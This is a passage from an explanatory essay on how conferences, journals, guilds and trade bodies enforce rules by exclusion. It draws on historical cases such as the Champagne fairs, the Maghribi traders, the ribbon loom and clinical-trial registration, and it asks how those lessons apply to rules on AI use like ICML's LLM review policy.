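# How Conferences, Journals, Guilds and Industry Associations Enforce Rules on AI

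## Private bodies, the penalties they hold and when exclusion deters

In March 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main venues for AI research, rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions. Each came from an author who had agreed to review other people's papers without a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, but then used one, according to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026).

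A private body is a non-state organisation that makes rules for people who want what it offers. ICML is one, as are journals, craft guilds, unions and trade associations. They have no police or prisons, and their main penalty is exclusion, which means refusing someone membership, publication, certification or work. Private bodies have kept order among their members this way for centuries, and since 2023 many have tried to regulate the use of AI in the same way.

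A private body can reach only people who want something it can withhold. Conferences and journals can withhold publication, which gives them power over authors. ICML has extended that power to reviewers. Every paper must have a nominated reciprocal reviewer, an author who reviews other papers as a condition of submitting one, and ICML warns that reviewers who fail in their duties may have all their own papers rejected. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large machine-learning conference, also uses rejection to penalise authors. For 2026 it announced that papers making extensive, undisclosed use of LLMs would be desk-rejected, meaning that the organisers would reject them without regard to peer review.

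Trade associations and trading clubs control membership, which is worth only as much as the business that outsiders cannot get. Professional boards control certification, which matters where employers or clients ask for it or a licensing law requires it. A union or guild may control work itself, if employers have agreed to hire on its terms or if a town forbids outsiders to practise the craft. Any body can also damage a person's reputation by publishing their name, even if the person wants nothing from that body, but the notice hurts only if other people read it and act on it.

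The rules fall into two groups. An AI-use norm governs whether and how people may use AI in their work, or requires them to disclose that they did. An AI safety norm is meant to limit harm from AI systems and applies to the people who study, build or release them. A body that can enforce the first kind may be unable to enforce the second. ICML can put pressure on researchers by threatening to reject their papers, because research careers depend on publication. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, depends on customers and investors and can post its results on its own website, so a rejected paper would do the company little harm, though it might seriously harm the employee who wrote it. Trade associations of developers can threaten to withdraw membership instead, but each firm may prefer that the others bear the burden of the rule.

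### When the threat is enough

Take someone who cares only about their own gain. That person will keep a rule if

p × L ≥ g

where p is the chance of being caught and punished, g is the gain from breaking the rule, and L is the loss that exclusion would bring. L is smaller than the full value of belonging. It is that value minus the outside option, which is whatever the excluded person or firm can still get elsewhere.

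Suppose, hypothetically, that using AI to write a review saves a reviewer 8 hours, and that losing a paper is as bad for them as losing 200 hours of work. The penalty then deters the reviewer if p, the chance of being caught, exceeds 8/200, or 4%. A conference that catches one offender in twenty, or 5%, would therefore deter this reviewer.

If a rival conference of nearly equal standing will take the rejected paper, the author might recover 150 of the 200 hours. The loss L then drops to 50 hours, and the detection rate needed to deter rises to 16%. If the author recovers 190 hours, the rate is 80%. Beyond 192 hours, no detection rate is high enough, because the loss is smaller than the 8 hours saved.

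The body can make up for a low detection rate by imposing a heavier penalty. If a reviewer would forfeit all three papers they have under submission, they stand to lose 600 hours, and a detection rate of 1.4% is enough to deter them. But heavier penalties also fall on people the body wrongly accuses. If honest reviewers face a chance q of punishment, the condition for deterrence becomes (p − q) × L ≥ g. An unreliable test therefore weakens the incentive to obey as well as harming innocent reviewers.

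Private bodies run into three limits, and they enter the condition in different places. Poor detection lowers p, and so does an organiser who catches offenders and then does nothing. Defection, which means escaping a rule by leaving the body, using a rival or complying only on paper, mostly lowers L. (Compliance on paper is the exception: the person stays in, and the body's chance of catching them falls.)

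Legitimacy is the acceptance by members and outsiders that a body has the right to make and enforce its rule. It is not a term in the inequality, but it affects how many people keep the rule without being watched, and so how many people the inequality has to hold for. It also affects whether the penalty is carried out, because a body relies on its members to exclude people. Editors have to reject their papers, employers have to decline to hire them, and other traders have to stop trading with them.

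Under ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, reviewers declared whether they would work under a ban on LLMs or a more permissive rule, and authors declared whether they required the ban for their own papers. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive rule had to review under the ban. Hundreds of reviewers broke the ban anyway, so conferences still need to detect violations even when reviewers have agreed to a rule.

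Enforcement can also make people less willing to behave well when no one is watching. Earlier research had found that after contracts and tangible sanctions are removed, people can be less trustworthy than if there had never been any. In *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?*, Kuwabara ran web-based experiments that simulated an online market and found that reputation systems, unlike contractual enforcement, can reinforce trustworthiness. A simulated market is very different from a profession, but the result gives private bodies some reason to consider what kind of enforcement they use, as well as how strict it is.

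### How traders enforced contracts without a state

Much of the theory of exclusion comes from economists who asked why merchants kept their word when no court could make them. A merchant at the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the late twelfth and early thirteenth centuries, could deliver worse goods than he had promised and never return. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) treats each deal as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but the two do best in total when both are honest. Two honest traders earn 1 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. If both cheat, neither earns anything.

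When two people trade with each other often, the fear of losing the relationship keeps them honest. Milgrom and colleagues proved that honesty can survive even if partners change every time, as long as traders learn of each other's conduct and value future trade enough. The cheat's next partner punishes them, even though someone else was the victim, and a trader who fails to punish is punished in turn. If traders never meet twice and know nothing of a partner's past, they all cheat at every opportunity.

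Telling everyone everything would be far too expensive in a large community. The model's cheaper solution is a "law merchant", a private judge who keeps a record of unpaid judgments. Before a deal, each trader pays a fee Q to ask whether the other has one. After the trade, a victim of cheating may complain, at a cost C, and the judge awards damages J. No one can force the cheat to pay, but an unpaid judgment stays on the record, and other traders then refuse to deal honestly with that person.

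One detail does a lot of the work. Only a trader who paid for a query beforehand may complain afterwards. Checking records protects the whole community, and a self-interested trader would happily leave it to others; the rule ties that public service to something the trader wants privately, the right to compensation. Milgrom and colleagues showed that the arrangement holds together if

(1 − Q) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max(α − 1, f(C))

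Here δ is the discount factor, the weight a trader gives to the next deal relative to the present one, and f(J) is the cost of paying damages of J, including anything lost in transferring the money. The left side is the value of all future honest trade. Damages must stay below that value, or the cheat will walk away instead of paying. They must also be large enough to cancel the gain from cheating, α − 1, and to make it worthwhile for the victim to complain.

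This is the enforcement condition again, with p equal to 1 and an outside option worth nothing. In one of the paper's numerical cases, honesty just holds even though cheating pays seven times as much as an honest deal, a query takes a third of the honest profit, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of any damages is lost in transfer. With δ at 0.9 and the honest profit set to 1, future honest trade is worth (2/3) × 9 = 6, which equals the gain from cheating, 7 − 1 = 6.

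A p of 1 is a generous assumption, and it suits trade better than AI use. A merchant who opens a bale of bad cloth knows about the fraud and has a reason to report it, but an author whose paper was reviewed by a chatbot may never find out. The basic model also assumes that the judge never errs or takes bribes. Milgrom and colleagues relaxed the assumption about bribes and found that a judge who lives on query fees can have reason not to extort honest traders, but they thought it harder to stop a judge from taking bribes to conceal what dishonest traders had done.

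At the real Champagne fairs, merchants did not have to query each other, because the people who controlled entry admitted only those in good standing. Size also helped, because a smaller rival fair would attract merchants who stayed long enough to cheat once and then returned to Champagne, where their standing was intact. Milgrom and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in their model, which does not fully account for trade outside a single centre (a merchant's outside option) or for how news of a fraud in one town would reach the next.

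Historians have since disputed whether the fairs worked this way. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, concluded that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts there, and that the fairs rose and declined with the policies of the public authorities. If they are right, the theorem still describes what could work, but the fairs, its leading example, do not illustrate it.

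### The Maghribi traders

The economist Avner Greif found a different case in letters that survived in a Cairo synagogue. They were written by the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. These merchants sent goods to agents overseas and could not watch them, so an agent could lie about the price or keep the cargo. Greif argued that agents stayed honest because a merchant's complaint would lose them business with the whole group, an account he restated and defended in *The Maghribi traders* (2012).

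Greif gives a different reason from the law merchant's for why merchants who had lost nothing would join in the punishment. If everyone expects that no one will hire a known cheat, the cheat has little left to lose and will probably cheat again, so each merchant does better to hire someone else. Merchants therefore shun cheats out of self-interest, and nobody has to punish those who don't. This works only if switching to an honest agent costs little, because a merchant facing a high cost may keep the cheat on.

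The letters give some idea of what exclusion felt like. Other traders accused Abūn ben Sadaqa, a merchant in Jerusalem, of embezzling a fellow Maghribi's money. Abūn wrote that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters, and that no one in those lands would partner with him. Exclusion through gossip happens quickly, and there is no procedure for reversing it. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, noted that even after Abūn cleared his name, he had little success in keeping or extending his circle of associates.

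Edwards and Ogilvie challenged this account too, arguing in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. They accepted that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates, but said that it was not exclusive and had no clear membership, and that the traders also used the courts, much as European merchants did.

Greif replied that he had never denied that traders used courts, and that the question was whether courts could hold a distant agent to a promise. By his count, the works Edwards and Ogilvie cite contain only four legal disputes over agency in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. In one of the contested cases, a merchant in Egypt appealed to a court several times against an agent in Tunisia without result, while other traders responded to the accusation by withholding money they owed the agent. Edwards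 and Ogilvie argue that the surviving papers are too skewed a sample to measure how much the law mattered. They may well be right, but that would weaken any confident claim about the courts as much as it weakens Greif's argument.

Later readers of the letters have mostly taken a middle position. Goldberg (2011), in *Making Reputation Work*, argued that the business community, acting as a group, helped enforce agreements, though in a rather different role from the one Greif proposed. In a later book, Goldberg describes traders who managed their agents through both gossip and legal mechanisms. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, examined more than 200 letters and explained private enforcement by the shape of the traders' networks. The safest reading is that reputation mattered a great deal and worked alongside courts, so the case is weak support for the idea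 that exclusion can enforce agreements by itself.

### Diamond dealers

The evidence is firmer for the New York Diamond Dealers Club, because its rules are written down and its members could be interviewed. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein 1992) describes a club with 2,000 members and, in most years, a waiting list. Members handled about 80% of the rough diamonds that entered the United States. A dealer could buy stones elsewhere, but at a disadvantage. Sellers routinely gave buyers thirty or sixty days to pay, so a good reputation also gave a dealer access to credit.

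New members signed an agreement to take diamond disputes with other members to the club's arbitrators instead of the courts. The club received around 150 complaints a year, and thirty to forty went to judgment. The arbitrators kept each case secret as long as the loser paid promptly. If the loser had not complied within ten working days, the club posted the judgment and the member's photograph in its rooms and informed every exchange in a world federation of twenty. Each exchange had agreed to enforce the others' judgments as far as local law allowed, so a defaulter could not easily start again abroad. Dealers also met repeatedly, so a member publicly known to have defaulted had future trade to lose.

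The arbitrators suspended members more often than they expelled them. Bernstein pointed out that an expelled dealer may feel there is nothing left to lose and sue the club. The threat of exclusion deters only someone who still has a place to lose, which is a reason to use expulsion sparingly. Dealers close to retirement are also hard to deter because they have little future trade at stake. Richman (2002), in *Community Enforcement of Informal Contracts*, found that family ties solve this problem because children inherit a good reputation, so their parents deal honestly through their last sale. Many of the cutters and brokers were Ultra-Orthodox Jews who valued their place in the religious community as much as their wealth. The arbitrators sometimes turned to rabbinical courts, which could ban a defaulter from that community.

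New York courts, however, upheld the agreement to arbitrate and could enforce an award. Winners seldom needed to go to court, because losers knew that a filing would make their default public.

Bernstein concluded that private rules outlast the legal alternative only while members find it in their interest to keep them. In the cotton industry, Bernstein described a private legal system that had endured since the mid-1800s, with written opinions and awards that merchants promptly obeyed. In the diamond trade, however, Richman (2017), in *An Autopsy of Cooperation*, reported that trust among dealers had eroded and that they had lost confidence in the industry's arbitration. Richman's *Ethnic Networks, Extralegal Certainty, and Globalisation* identified pressures on the trade including cheaper labour in India and the decision of De Beers, which long controlled most of the supply of rough stones,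 to bypass the middlemen and sell directly to consumers. Dealers have less to lose by leaving a judgment unpaid when they expect less business from one another.

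## Earlier attempts to control a technology or practice by exclusion

Medieval traders and diamond dealers mostly used exclusion to make people keep their promises. A conference that restricts AI has a harder task, because it wants people to give up a tool they find useful, or at least admit to using it. Private bodies have tried this kind of control before. Craft guilds fought machines that threatened their members' work. An American medical board threatened to revoke the certificates of anaesthesiologists who helped execute prisoners, and a group of medical journals refused to publish clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance. The journals came closest to succeeding, though they were less successful than early figures suggested.

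### What a guild could withhold

A craft guild was an association of the master artisans in one trade, usually in one town. By the thirteenth century guilds had spread across much of Europe. For the next 300 to 600 years, anyone who wanted to practise a craft or trade in most European towns needed a licence from its guild, according to *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie, 2014). A newcomer usually started as an apprentice, working for a master for several years for little or no pay. The apprentice then became a journeyman, who worked for masters by the day, often at capped wages. To become a master and open a workshop, a journeyman might have to pass an examination or make a "masterpiece" for the guild to judge.

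Many guilds restricted entry further. Paris had half a million inhabitants in the seventeenth century, but its clockmakers' guild allowed no more than 72 masters. Most guilds shut out Jews, migrants and people of illegitimate birth, and very few admitted women other than masters' widows, who had fewer rights. Entry was also expensive. In the sixteenth century the Paris grocers charged a journeyman about nine years' wages for mastership.

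People who paid these sums must have expected membership to be worth at least as much, so a master threatened with expulsion had a lot to lose. However, the punishments that Ogilvie describes are mostly fines, and public authorities often imposed them or supported the guild that did. In 1669 a German town court fined the weaver Hannss Schrotter a maidservant's average annual wage for employing a female servant to weave, against his guild's rules. In 1781 a guild in Normandy fined a journeyman pinmaker as much as he would earn in five years for leaving his master against its rules, and the municipality supported the guild. Courts also punished customers. In Bohemia in 1662, after the local tailors' guild complained, a count's court fined three villagers for buying cheap clothes from tailors outside the guild. With this kind of help, a guild could enforce its rules against people who had never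 joined it and wanted nothing from it, which a conference or journal cannot do.

Guilds were much worse at finding breaches. Officers called searchers inspected workshops, but Epstein argues in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* (1998) that searches were rather unusual and easy to evade. In the seventeenth century, when London had nearly half a million people, the Coopers (the barrel-makers' guild) visited no more than thirty workplaces every three months. Searchers also saw only the finished product, so a craftsman could change how he made something without their noticing. Ogilvie agrees that inspection was weak but blames incentives more. Inspectors had to report their own colleagues, and a German cloth inspector complained in 1660 that anyone who spoke up "incurs great enmity". Guilds also punished their own members' bad workmanship too mildly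 to deter it.

Guilds enforced their rules more successfully when a competitor had a reason to complain. In 1742, a local nailsmith reported a villager's wife for selling nails from elsewhere, and a town court jailed her. Like a merchant who opens a bale of bad cloth, the nailsmith knew about the breach and was losing money because of it.

Many people escaped the guilds. In Vienna in 1736, only 32% of more than 10,000 master artisans belonged to one. Others worked in suburbs beyond a guild's jurisdiction or moved production to the countryside, and in 1706 illegal wigmakers in Paris were bribing guild officials with one to two years of a journeyman's wages. Epstein argues that evasion on this scale shows guild powers were often illusory. Ogilvie argues that the bribes show the rules had force, because nobody would pay that much to avoid a rule that had none. Black-market workers faced higher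 costs and the constant risk of prosecution. Both historians can be right, because evading a rule can be expensive even when most people do it.

### The ribbon loom

An ordinary loom wove one ribbon at a time. In the late sixteenth century, inventors built a loom with several shuttles, which let one person weave many ribbons at once. The machine threatened a great many weavers, because ribbons both fastened and decorated clothes, and baroque fashion had created a mass market for them. The authorities in Danzig suppressed it around 1579. (According to a story printed in the seventeenth century, the city council secretly killed the inventor.) But an inventor patented the loom in Holland in 1604, and it reached London around 1614.

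The London weavers' guild was divided over new looms. According to Epstein, silk merchants, wholesalers and the richer master weavers brought in looms that were up to eight times as productive as the old ones. The small masters and journeymen, who had little capital and lived by their skill, fiercely opposed them. A guild rule against the new looms would therefore have meant one group of members disciplining another.

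Dutch weavers had more success at first. The Dutch authorities restricted the use of the ribbon loom in 1623, renewed the restrictions in 1639 and 1648, and banned its export. The export ban failed in 1667, when Emanuel Hoffmann, a Basel merchant, smuggled home a loom from Haarlem that could weave up to sixteen ribbons at a time. According to Burghartz's *Aufbruch in den Kapitalismus 1670–1810*, a history of Basel's entry into capitalism, Hoffmann persuaded the city council to allow the machine, other producers copied him, and by 1670 Basel had 22 of the new looms.

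That year the guild weavers complained to the council. They feared the competition, and they also feared that the German states would ban all Basel ribbons because buyers there thought the machine-made ones inferior. The weavers knew which merchants were using the looms, but they needed the council to act. The council had been listening to a new board of merchants that saw the potential for a large export trade in machine-made ribbons. The merchants also offered to pay a new export tax on everything the looms produced, and the council sided with them.

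The weavers were right about the German ban, which the Holy Roman Emperor imposed in 1685 on the sale of goods made on the new looms. In 1719 the trimmings-makers of Augsburg got a later emperor to renew the import ban. Ogilvie notes that most European governments blocked cheap ribbons from Basel or the Netherlands at some point. These bans did harm. In 1719 Basel's merchants warned that several thousand people in the city and countryside would starve, and their diplomats achieved little at the imperial court in Vienna. But Basel then reached a fairly cheap settlement in Frankfurt that kept the Frankfurt fair open to its traders. Basel had already become the leading supplier of silk ribbons to the Empire during the 1680s, the decade of the first ban.

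Saxony banned the loom in 1720. It lifted the ban in 1765 because other German states had already lifted theirs, and began paying weavers a bounty of up to fifty thalers for each new loom.

Opponents of the ribbon loom could get it banned in one town or state, but the ban had to hold everywhere to work. Each place that kept the ban made it more profitable for another to drop it, because weavers there could then undersell everyone still weaving one ribbon at a time. Even imperial decrees did not solve this, because Basel was outside the emperors' effective control and traders in Frankfurt wanted its goods.

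Guild resistance sometimes succeeded, even in Basel. A 1655 ordinance of the silk dyers' guild forbade merchants without guild training to employ journeymen or apprentices in dyeing. Ribbon manufacturers complained for decades that the dyers could not produce fashionable colours such as *ponceau*, a deep red, and they sent much of their yarn to Zurich, Bern, northern Italy and even Holland. The council first let some firms dye certain colours themselves, but in 1745 it banned the manufacturers from dyeing. Burghartz credits the organisation of the dyeing families. The dyers' monopoly lasted partly because it became less of a burden to the manufacturers. The council raised the number of workers each master could employ and gave the manufacturers a say in prices, and Burghartz adds that the dyers later adapted better to what the manufacturers needed. She found no further complaints in the second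 half of the century.

### Did guilds hold back new techniques or spread them?

Historians disagree about whether the ribbon loom was typical. Epstein thought guilds existed mainly to make training possible. A master who takes on an apprentice loses money at first, through wasted materials and time spent teaching, and recovers it later by paying the trained apprentice less than the market wage. A rival who has spent nothing on training can offer a higher wage and poach the apprentice as soon as they are useful. If masters expect this, they train too few people. Guilds prevented poaching by making membership compulsory and boycotting offenders. They also protected apprentices from masters who might use them as cheap labour and then dismiss them, and found them new masters if theirs died.

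In Epstein's account, new techniques spread as a by-product of this system. Masters set up shop near each other and could watch the apprentices and one another's methods. Journeymen carried what they had learned from town to town. An inventor could keep a discovery within the guild and profit from it for a while. Epstein cited two estimates as evidence that guild crafts improved. One was that labour productivity in high-quality woollen cloth rose by about 240% between the late thirteenth and the seventeenth centuries, and the other was that productivity in Lyon's book trade rose by around 750% between 1500 and 1572.

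Epstein also predicted that guilds would welcome techniques that made skill more valuable and resist expensive machines that replaced it, because craftsmen had invested years in their skills. English patents between 1660 and 1799 fit this pattern. Fewer than 20% were for innovations that saved labour, while more than 60% were meant to save capital or improve quality. The ribbon loom was the kind of machine that small craftsmen had reason to resist. Some other famous refusals look more reasonable on inspection. Makers of fine cloth rejected the early fulling mill, a water-powered machine for beating woollen cloth, because it damaged good fabric, and dropped their opposition after it improved.

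Ogilvie replies that most skilled urban producers belonged to guilds, so guild members would inevitably produce many inventions. The useful comparison is between places with strong guilds and places with weak ones or none. By 1782, 85% of Normandy's cotton manufacturing took place in small enclaves where guilds had no power. The mechanical inventions of England's Industrial Revolution appeared in towns without guilds, such as Manchester and Birmingham, rather than in the old guild towns. In Brno, in what is now the Czech Republic, the woollen industry began to grow rapidly in the 1760s, as soon as the weavers' guilds lost their control over entry and technology.

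Ogilvie also doubts that guilds trained people as well as Epstein supposed. The ribbon-makers' guild of Rouen admitted fewer than a tenth of its masters after a guild apprenticeship. More than half were masters' sons who had never served one, and a third had bought special privileges. This pattern fits an association that wanted to look after its members' families and sell places to rich outsiders better than one that wanted to guarantee skill.

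Ogilvie probably has the better case on the net effect of guilds. Epstein's productivity figures show that guild industries could improve a great deal, but they have no comparison group, so they cannot show that the industries would have improved less without guilds. Ogilvie's comparisons with places that had no guilds do address that, although those places often had other advantages, such as cheap rural labour or a ruler who wanted new industries. *A review essay on The European Guilds*, which discusses Ogilvie's later book, concluded that guilds mainly benefited their members at other people's expense.

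The two positions differ less on the loom itself. In the essay collection *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800* (Epstein and Prak, 2008), the historian Ulrich Pfister concluded that guilds supplied the trained workers needed for the loom to spread, even where members resisted it. In the same book, Francesca Trivellato argued from the silk and glass trades of Venice that it is more useful to ask why particular guilds accepted some innovations and refused others than to ask whether guilds in general supported or opposed innovation.

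Epstein and Ogilvie also agree that guilds could not keep their restrictions in force without political support, which matters for any private body with a rule about technology. Ogilvie adds that outsiders have reason to be suspicious of such rules, because guilds said they were protecting quality, and sometimes they were, but the same rules protected their incomes. A profession that bans AI from its work today may also have both motives, and outsiders will want to know which one decided the rule.

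### Anaesthesiologists and lethal injection

In 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology decided that anaesthesiologists who took part in executions by lethal injection could lose their certification. It did so by adopting the American Medical Association's ethical position on capital punishment, which bars doctors from prescribing or giving the drugs, monitoring the prisoner's vital signs or advising the execution team. A doctor may still relieve a condemned prisoner's suffering before the execution, and may certify the death after someone else has declared it.

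The medical association had opposed doctors' participation for years, but the most it could do was expel a member, and American doctors can practise without belonging to it. The certifying board had a stronger penalty, because many hospitals will not let an anaesthesiologist work there without board certification. Doctors need a state licence to practise, whereas certification is a voluntary credential showing that they have completed specialist training and passed examinations. An anaesthesiologist cannot easily get round the hospitals' requirement by opening a private office, because most of the work is in operating theatres that belong to someone else.

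The penalty was therefore far larger than anything a doctor could gain by breaking the rule. Suppose an anaesthesiologist would lose $2 million in future earnings without the certificate, and a prison pays $10,000 for help with an execution. The doctor would lose money on average if the chance of being caught were above 0.5%. The chance may well have been low, because many states keep the names of their execution teams secret. The board could not inspect death chambers and had to rely on lawsuits, journalists or a colleague's report.

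The anaesthesiology board's rule against taking part in executions could plausibly deter certified anaesthesiologists, even though the board would rarely catch one. It could not stop executions, because states did not need anaesthesiologists to carry them out. Kentucky's procedure, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Baze v. Rees* in 2008, used an emergency medical technician and a phlebotomist, someone trained to draw blood, to insert the needles. Other states used nurses, paramedics or doctors from other specialties, over whom the board had no authority. The United States executed 52 people in 2009, 46 in 2010 and 43 in 2011, nearly all by lethal injection. This decline is not good evidence that the rule worked, because a shortage of one of the main execution drugs began at about the same time.

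Four years earlier, in 2006, anaesthesiologists did stop an execution by refusing to take part, because California could not replace them with technicians that night. A federal judge had allowed the state to execute Michael Morales with its usual three drugs only if a qualified person made sure that he was unconscious. One drug was an anaesthetic, one paralysed the body and one stopped the heart, so a prisoner whose anaesthetic failed could be in great pain and unable to show it. Two anaesthesiologists agreed to attend, but they withdrew hours before the execution, when they learned that they might have to step in if Morales woke up, and California called it off.

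Whether the board's rule failed depends on its purpose. The board worried that patients would associate anaesthesiologists with executions, and keeping its members out of executions addresses that worry, whoever replaces them. The rule did little for anyone who wanted fewer executions. Those who wanted executions to be less painful might think it made things worse, and some doctors did argue that a skilled anaesthesiologist could spare a prisoner suffering that an untrained team might cause. The people who stay away from a practice are often the ones who would have been most careful about it, a drawback of exclusion that a private body can easily overlook.

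As a private organisation, the anaesthesiology board had one advantage over a public regulator. North Carolina's medical board, which licenses doctors on behalf of the state, announced in 2007 that it might discipline those who took part in executions. The state's supreme court ruled in 2009 that it could not, because state law required a doctor to be present. That ruling concerned a public agency's power over licences, not a private organisation's decisions about whom to certify.

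### Registering clinical trials

The problem was different for medical journals, which saw only part of the evidence. If a drug company runs ten trials and submits only the three that turned out well, every published paper may be accurate and doctors will still overrate the drug. Researchers can also mislead readers about a single trial. They might plan to measure whether patients live longer, find that they don't, and report an improvement in some other measure as though it had been the trial's main goal.

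In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its members would stop publishing trials that had not been registered. The members included the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *BMJ*. Researchers register a trial by entering its design in a free public database. The entry includes the treatment, the number of patients they plan to enrol and the primary outcome, the main result the trial sets out to measure. Readers can compare the published paper with this plan. If no paper appears, the entry remains as evidence that the trial took place.

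*Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias* (Huić, Marušić and Marušić, 2011) describes two deadlines for registering clinical trials. Researchers who started enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 had to register the trial before the first patient joined. Those whose trials were already under way had until 13 September 2005.

Requiring registration at the start of a trial made the threat much stronger. A company would gladly forgo publishing a failed trial, so a rule that applied only at the end would have missed the trials the editors most wanted to see. At the start nobody knows how a trial will turn out, so a company that hopes for a paper in *The Lancet* has to register every trial that might earn one, including those that later disappoint. The journals could therefore influence far more trials than they had room to print. Complying was also easy, since it meant filling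 in a form, although sponsors worried at first about the burden and about giving information to competitors.

The rule had a visible effect almost at once. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), who worked on ClinicalTrials.gov, the largest registry, reported in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* that the number of registered trials rose 73%, from 13,153 in May to 22,714 in October. In May, 10% of the drug industry's entries for trials of treatments did not properly name the treatment, a problem they traced to four companies. By October the figure was 2%. But among the 2,670 studies that companies registered between the two dates, the primary outcome field was blank for 24% and very vague for some of the others.

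This before-and-after comparison cannot show how many trials researchers would have registered without the rule, because other pressures to register were growing at the same time. New York's attorney general had sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline in 2004 over unpublished trials of an antidepressant, and a US law of 1997 already required the registration of some trials for serious diseases. The count also combines new trials with a backlog of old ones that researchers were hurrying to enter before September. It cannot show what share of all trials were registered, because a registry has no record of unregistered trials.

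Still, the journals very probably caused most of the jump. Huić and colleagues note that registrations rose dramatically around the editors' second deadline, and no other pressure was tied to that date. The increase also lasted longer than a backlog would explain. *Update on Trials Registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007), the committee editors' review of their own policy, reports that by April 2007 the registry held more than 40,000 trials and was gaining over 200 a week. Scores of other journals had adopted the rule by then. The editors were confident enough in the rule to extend it in July 2008 to early-stage trials, which they had exempted.

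### Registered, but late or incomplete

Later researchers checked whether published trials had followed the rule, which could not be determined from the totals. They needed no inside information, because the registry records when each entry was made and ClinicalTrials.gov keeps earlier versions of each entry.

*Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* (Scott, Rucklidge and Mulder, 2015) examined five leading psychiatry journals that required trials to be registered in advance. Of the 181 trials that should have complied, 21 were unregistered and 61 were registered late, about half of those by a year or more. Only 60, or 33%, were registered before enrolment with a clearly stated primary outcome. In more than half of these, researchers later changed the outcome or its timing, either in the registry or in the published paper. The remaining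 26 trials, 14% of the total, fully met the rule's aims.

Gopal, Wallach and colleagues (2018), in *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration*, found somewhat better results in ten high-impact journals belonging to American medical societies. Of 486 trials published between 2010 and 2015, 340 (70%) were registered on time and 47 (10%) were unregistered. The other 99, or 23% of the 439 registered trials, were registered late, 67 of them so late that the researchers could already have seen outcome data from their first patients. These results are better than those in psychiatry partly because Gopal and colleagues allowed 30 days' grace after enrolment began, whereas Scott and colleagues allowed none and also required a clear outcome.

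In the society journals, 89% of trials published without registration reported favourable findings, against 64% of registered ones. Researchers without a public plan may have chosen their outcomes after seeing the results, or journals may have been more willing to overlook a missing registration when the result was exciting.

Many trials in the committee's own journals had poor registry entries. Huić and colleagues examined 152 registered trials that these journals published between September 2005 and April 2008. At first registration, 39% had left the primary outcome field blank, although most of these gave the information elsewhere in the entry. In 78%, the planned number of patients in the registry did not match the published paper. Trials registered before recruitment, which had met the most important deadline, were more likely to have gaps than those registered afterwards (77% against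 48%). Some researchers were evidently registering early to meet the deadline and leaving the details for later. The editors had said they would treat an entry with missing fields as inadequate, but they published these trials anyway.

It would have taken an editor a few minutes to compare the date of registration with the date the first patient enrolled. Journals could therefore detect nearly every late registration, and many published the trials regardless. In the deterrence condition, p is the chance of being caught *and punished*, and here the second part was missing. It isn't hard to see why. A late registration cannot be put right afterwards, so an editor who applies the rule strictly must turn away a trial that may be useful to patients, and whose authors can offer it to another journal. (What happens to such trials was the subject of a 2026 study in the *BMJ*.)

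In 2007, Congress strengthened the rule with a law that required sponsors to register most trials of drugs and devices regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Sponsors also had to post the results of many of these trials, whether or not a journal published them, and could be fined up to $10,000 a day for violations. The law applied even to sponsors who had given up on publishing a trial, and who therefore had no reason to fear rejection by a journal.

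Gopal and colleagues found that late registration was less common among trials of regulated treatments, trials with American sites and trials with industry funding. The law may be the reason, but these trials are also the most likely to be backed by a large company with staff whose job is to meet deadlines. The comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

### Why the journals did better

The journals' rule was imperfect, but it changed what most researchers did, and neither the guilds that fought the ribbon loom nor the anaesthesiologists' board achieved as much. One of the journals' two advantages was the registry. An editor only had to look up a number, whereas a guild had to send someone into a workshop and a medical board had to learn the names of people the state was hiding. Outsiders could also audit the editors, which nobody could have done with a guild's searchers. Scott, Gopal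 and their colleagues used the registry to show that editors were neglecting their own rule.

The other advantage was that a handful of journals controlled publication that most trial researchers wanted and could not easily get elsewhere. There were only twelve member journals in 2007, few enough to agree to refuse unregistered trials and to start on the same day, so a researcher could not avoid the policy by choosing *The Lancet* over *JAMA*. The ribbon weavers would have needed the same agreement from every town and prince in the region. The anaesthesiology board, the main certifier in its specialty, had as much control over its own members as the journals had over researchers, but prisons could do without those members.

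A conference that restricts AI has leverage because researchers badly want their papers accepted, but it usually can't easily detect violations. No public register records whether a reviewer pasted a manuscript into a chatbot, so the organisers have to infer it from the text of the review or write a rule that depends less on detection.

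## Choosing the rule: a ban, a duty to disclose, or responsibility for errors

Since 2023, private bodies have tried four main kinds of rule on AI use. Some ban AI outright. Others let people use AI as long as they disclose it. Some focus mostly on the result and punish authors for AI errors they failed to catch. For 2027, a leading computer science conference has asked authors to show that they understand their own papers. The choice of rule affects what organisers have to look for when they suspect a breach, and who bears the burden when everyone obeys.

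| Rule | Examples | Evidence of a breach | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Some Chinese journals, the Nebula Awards | Signs of AI in the wording, or a confession | People who need help with the language |
| Disclosure | Medical journals, ICLR | Signs of AI use and no declaration | Authors who declare, if readers then trust them less |
| Responsibility for errors | arXiv, ICLR | A fake reference, or a chatbot's remark left in the text | Careless authors, their co-authors and the moderators |
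| Proof of understanding | STOC 2027 | An author who cannot explain the paper | Every author, including those who never use AI |

### Bans
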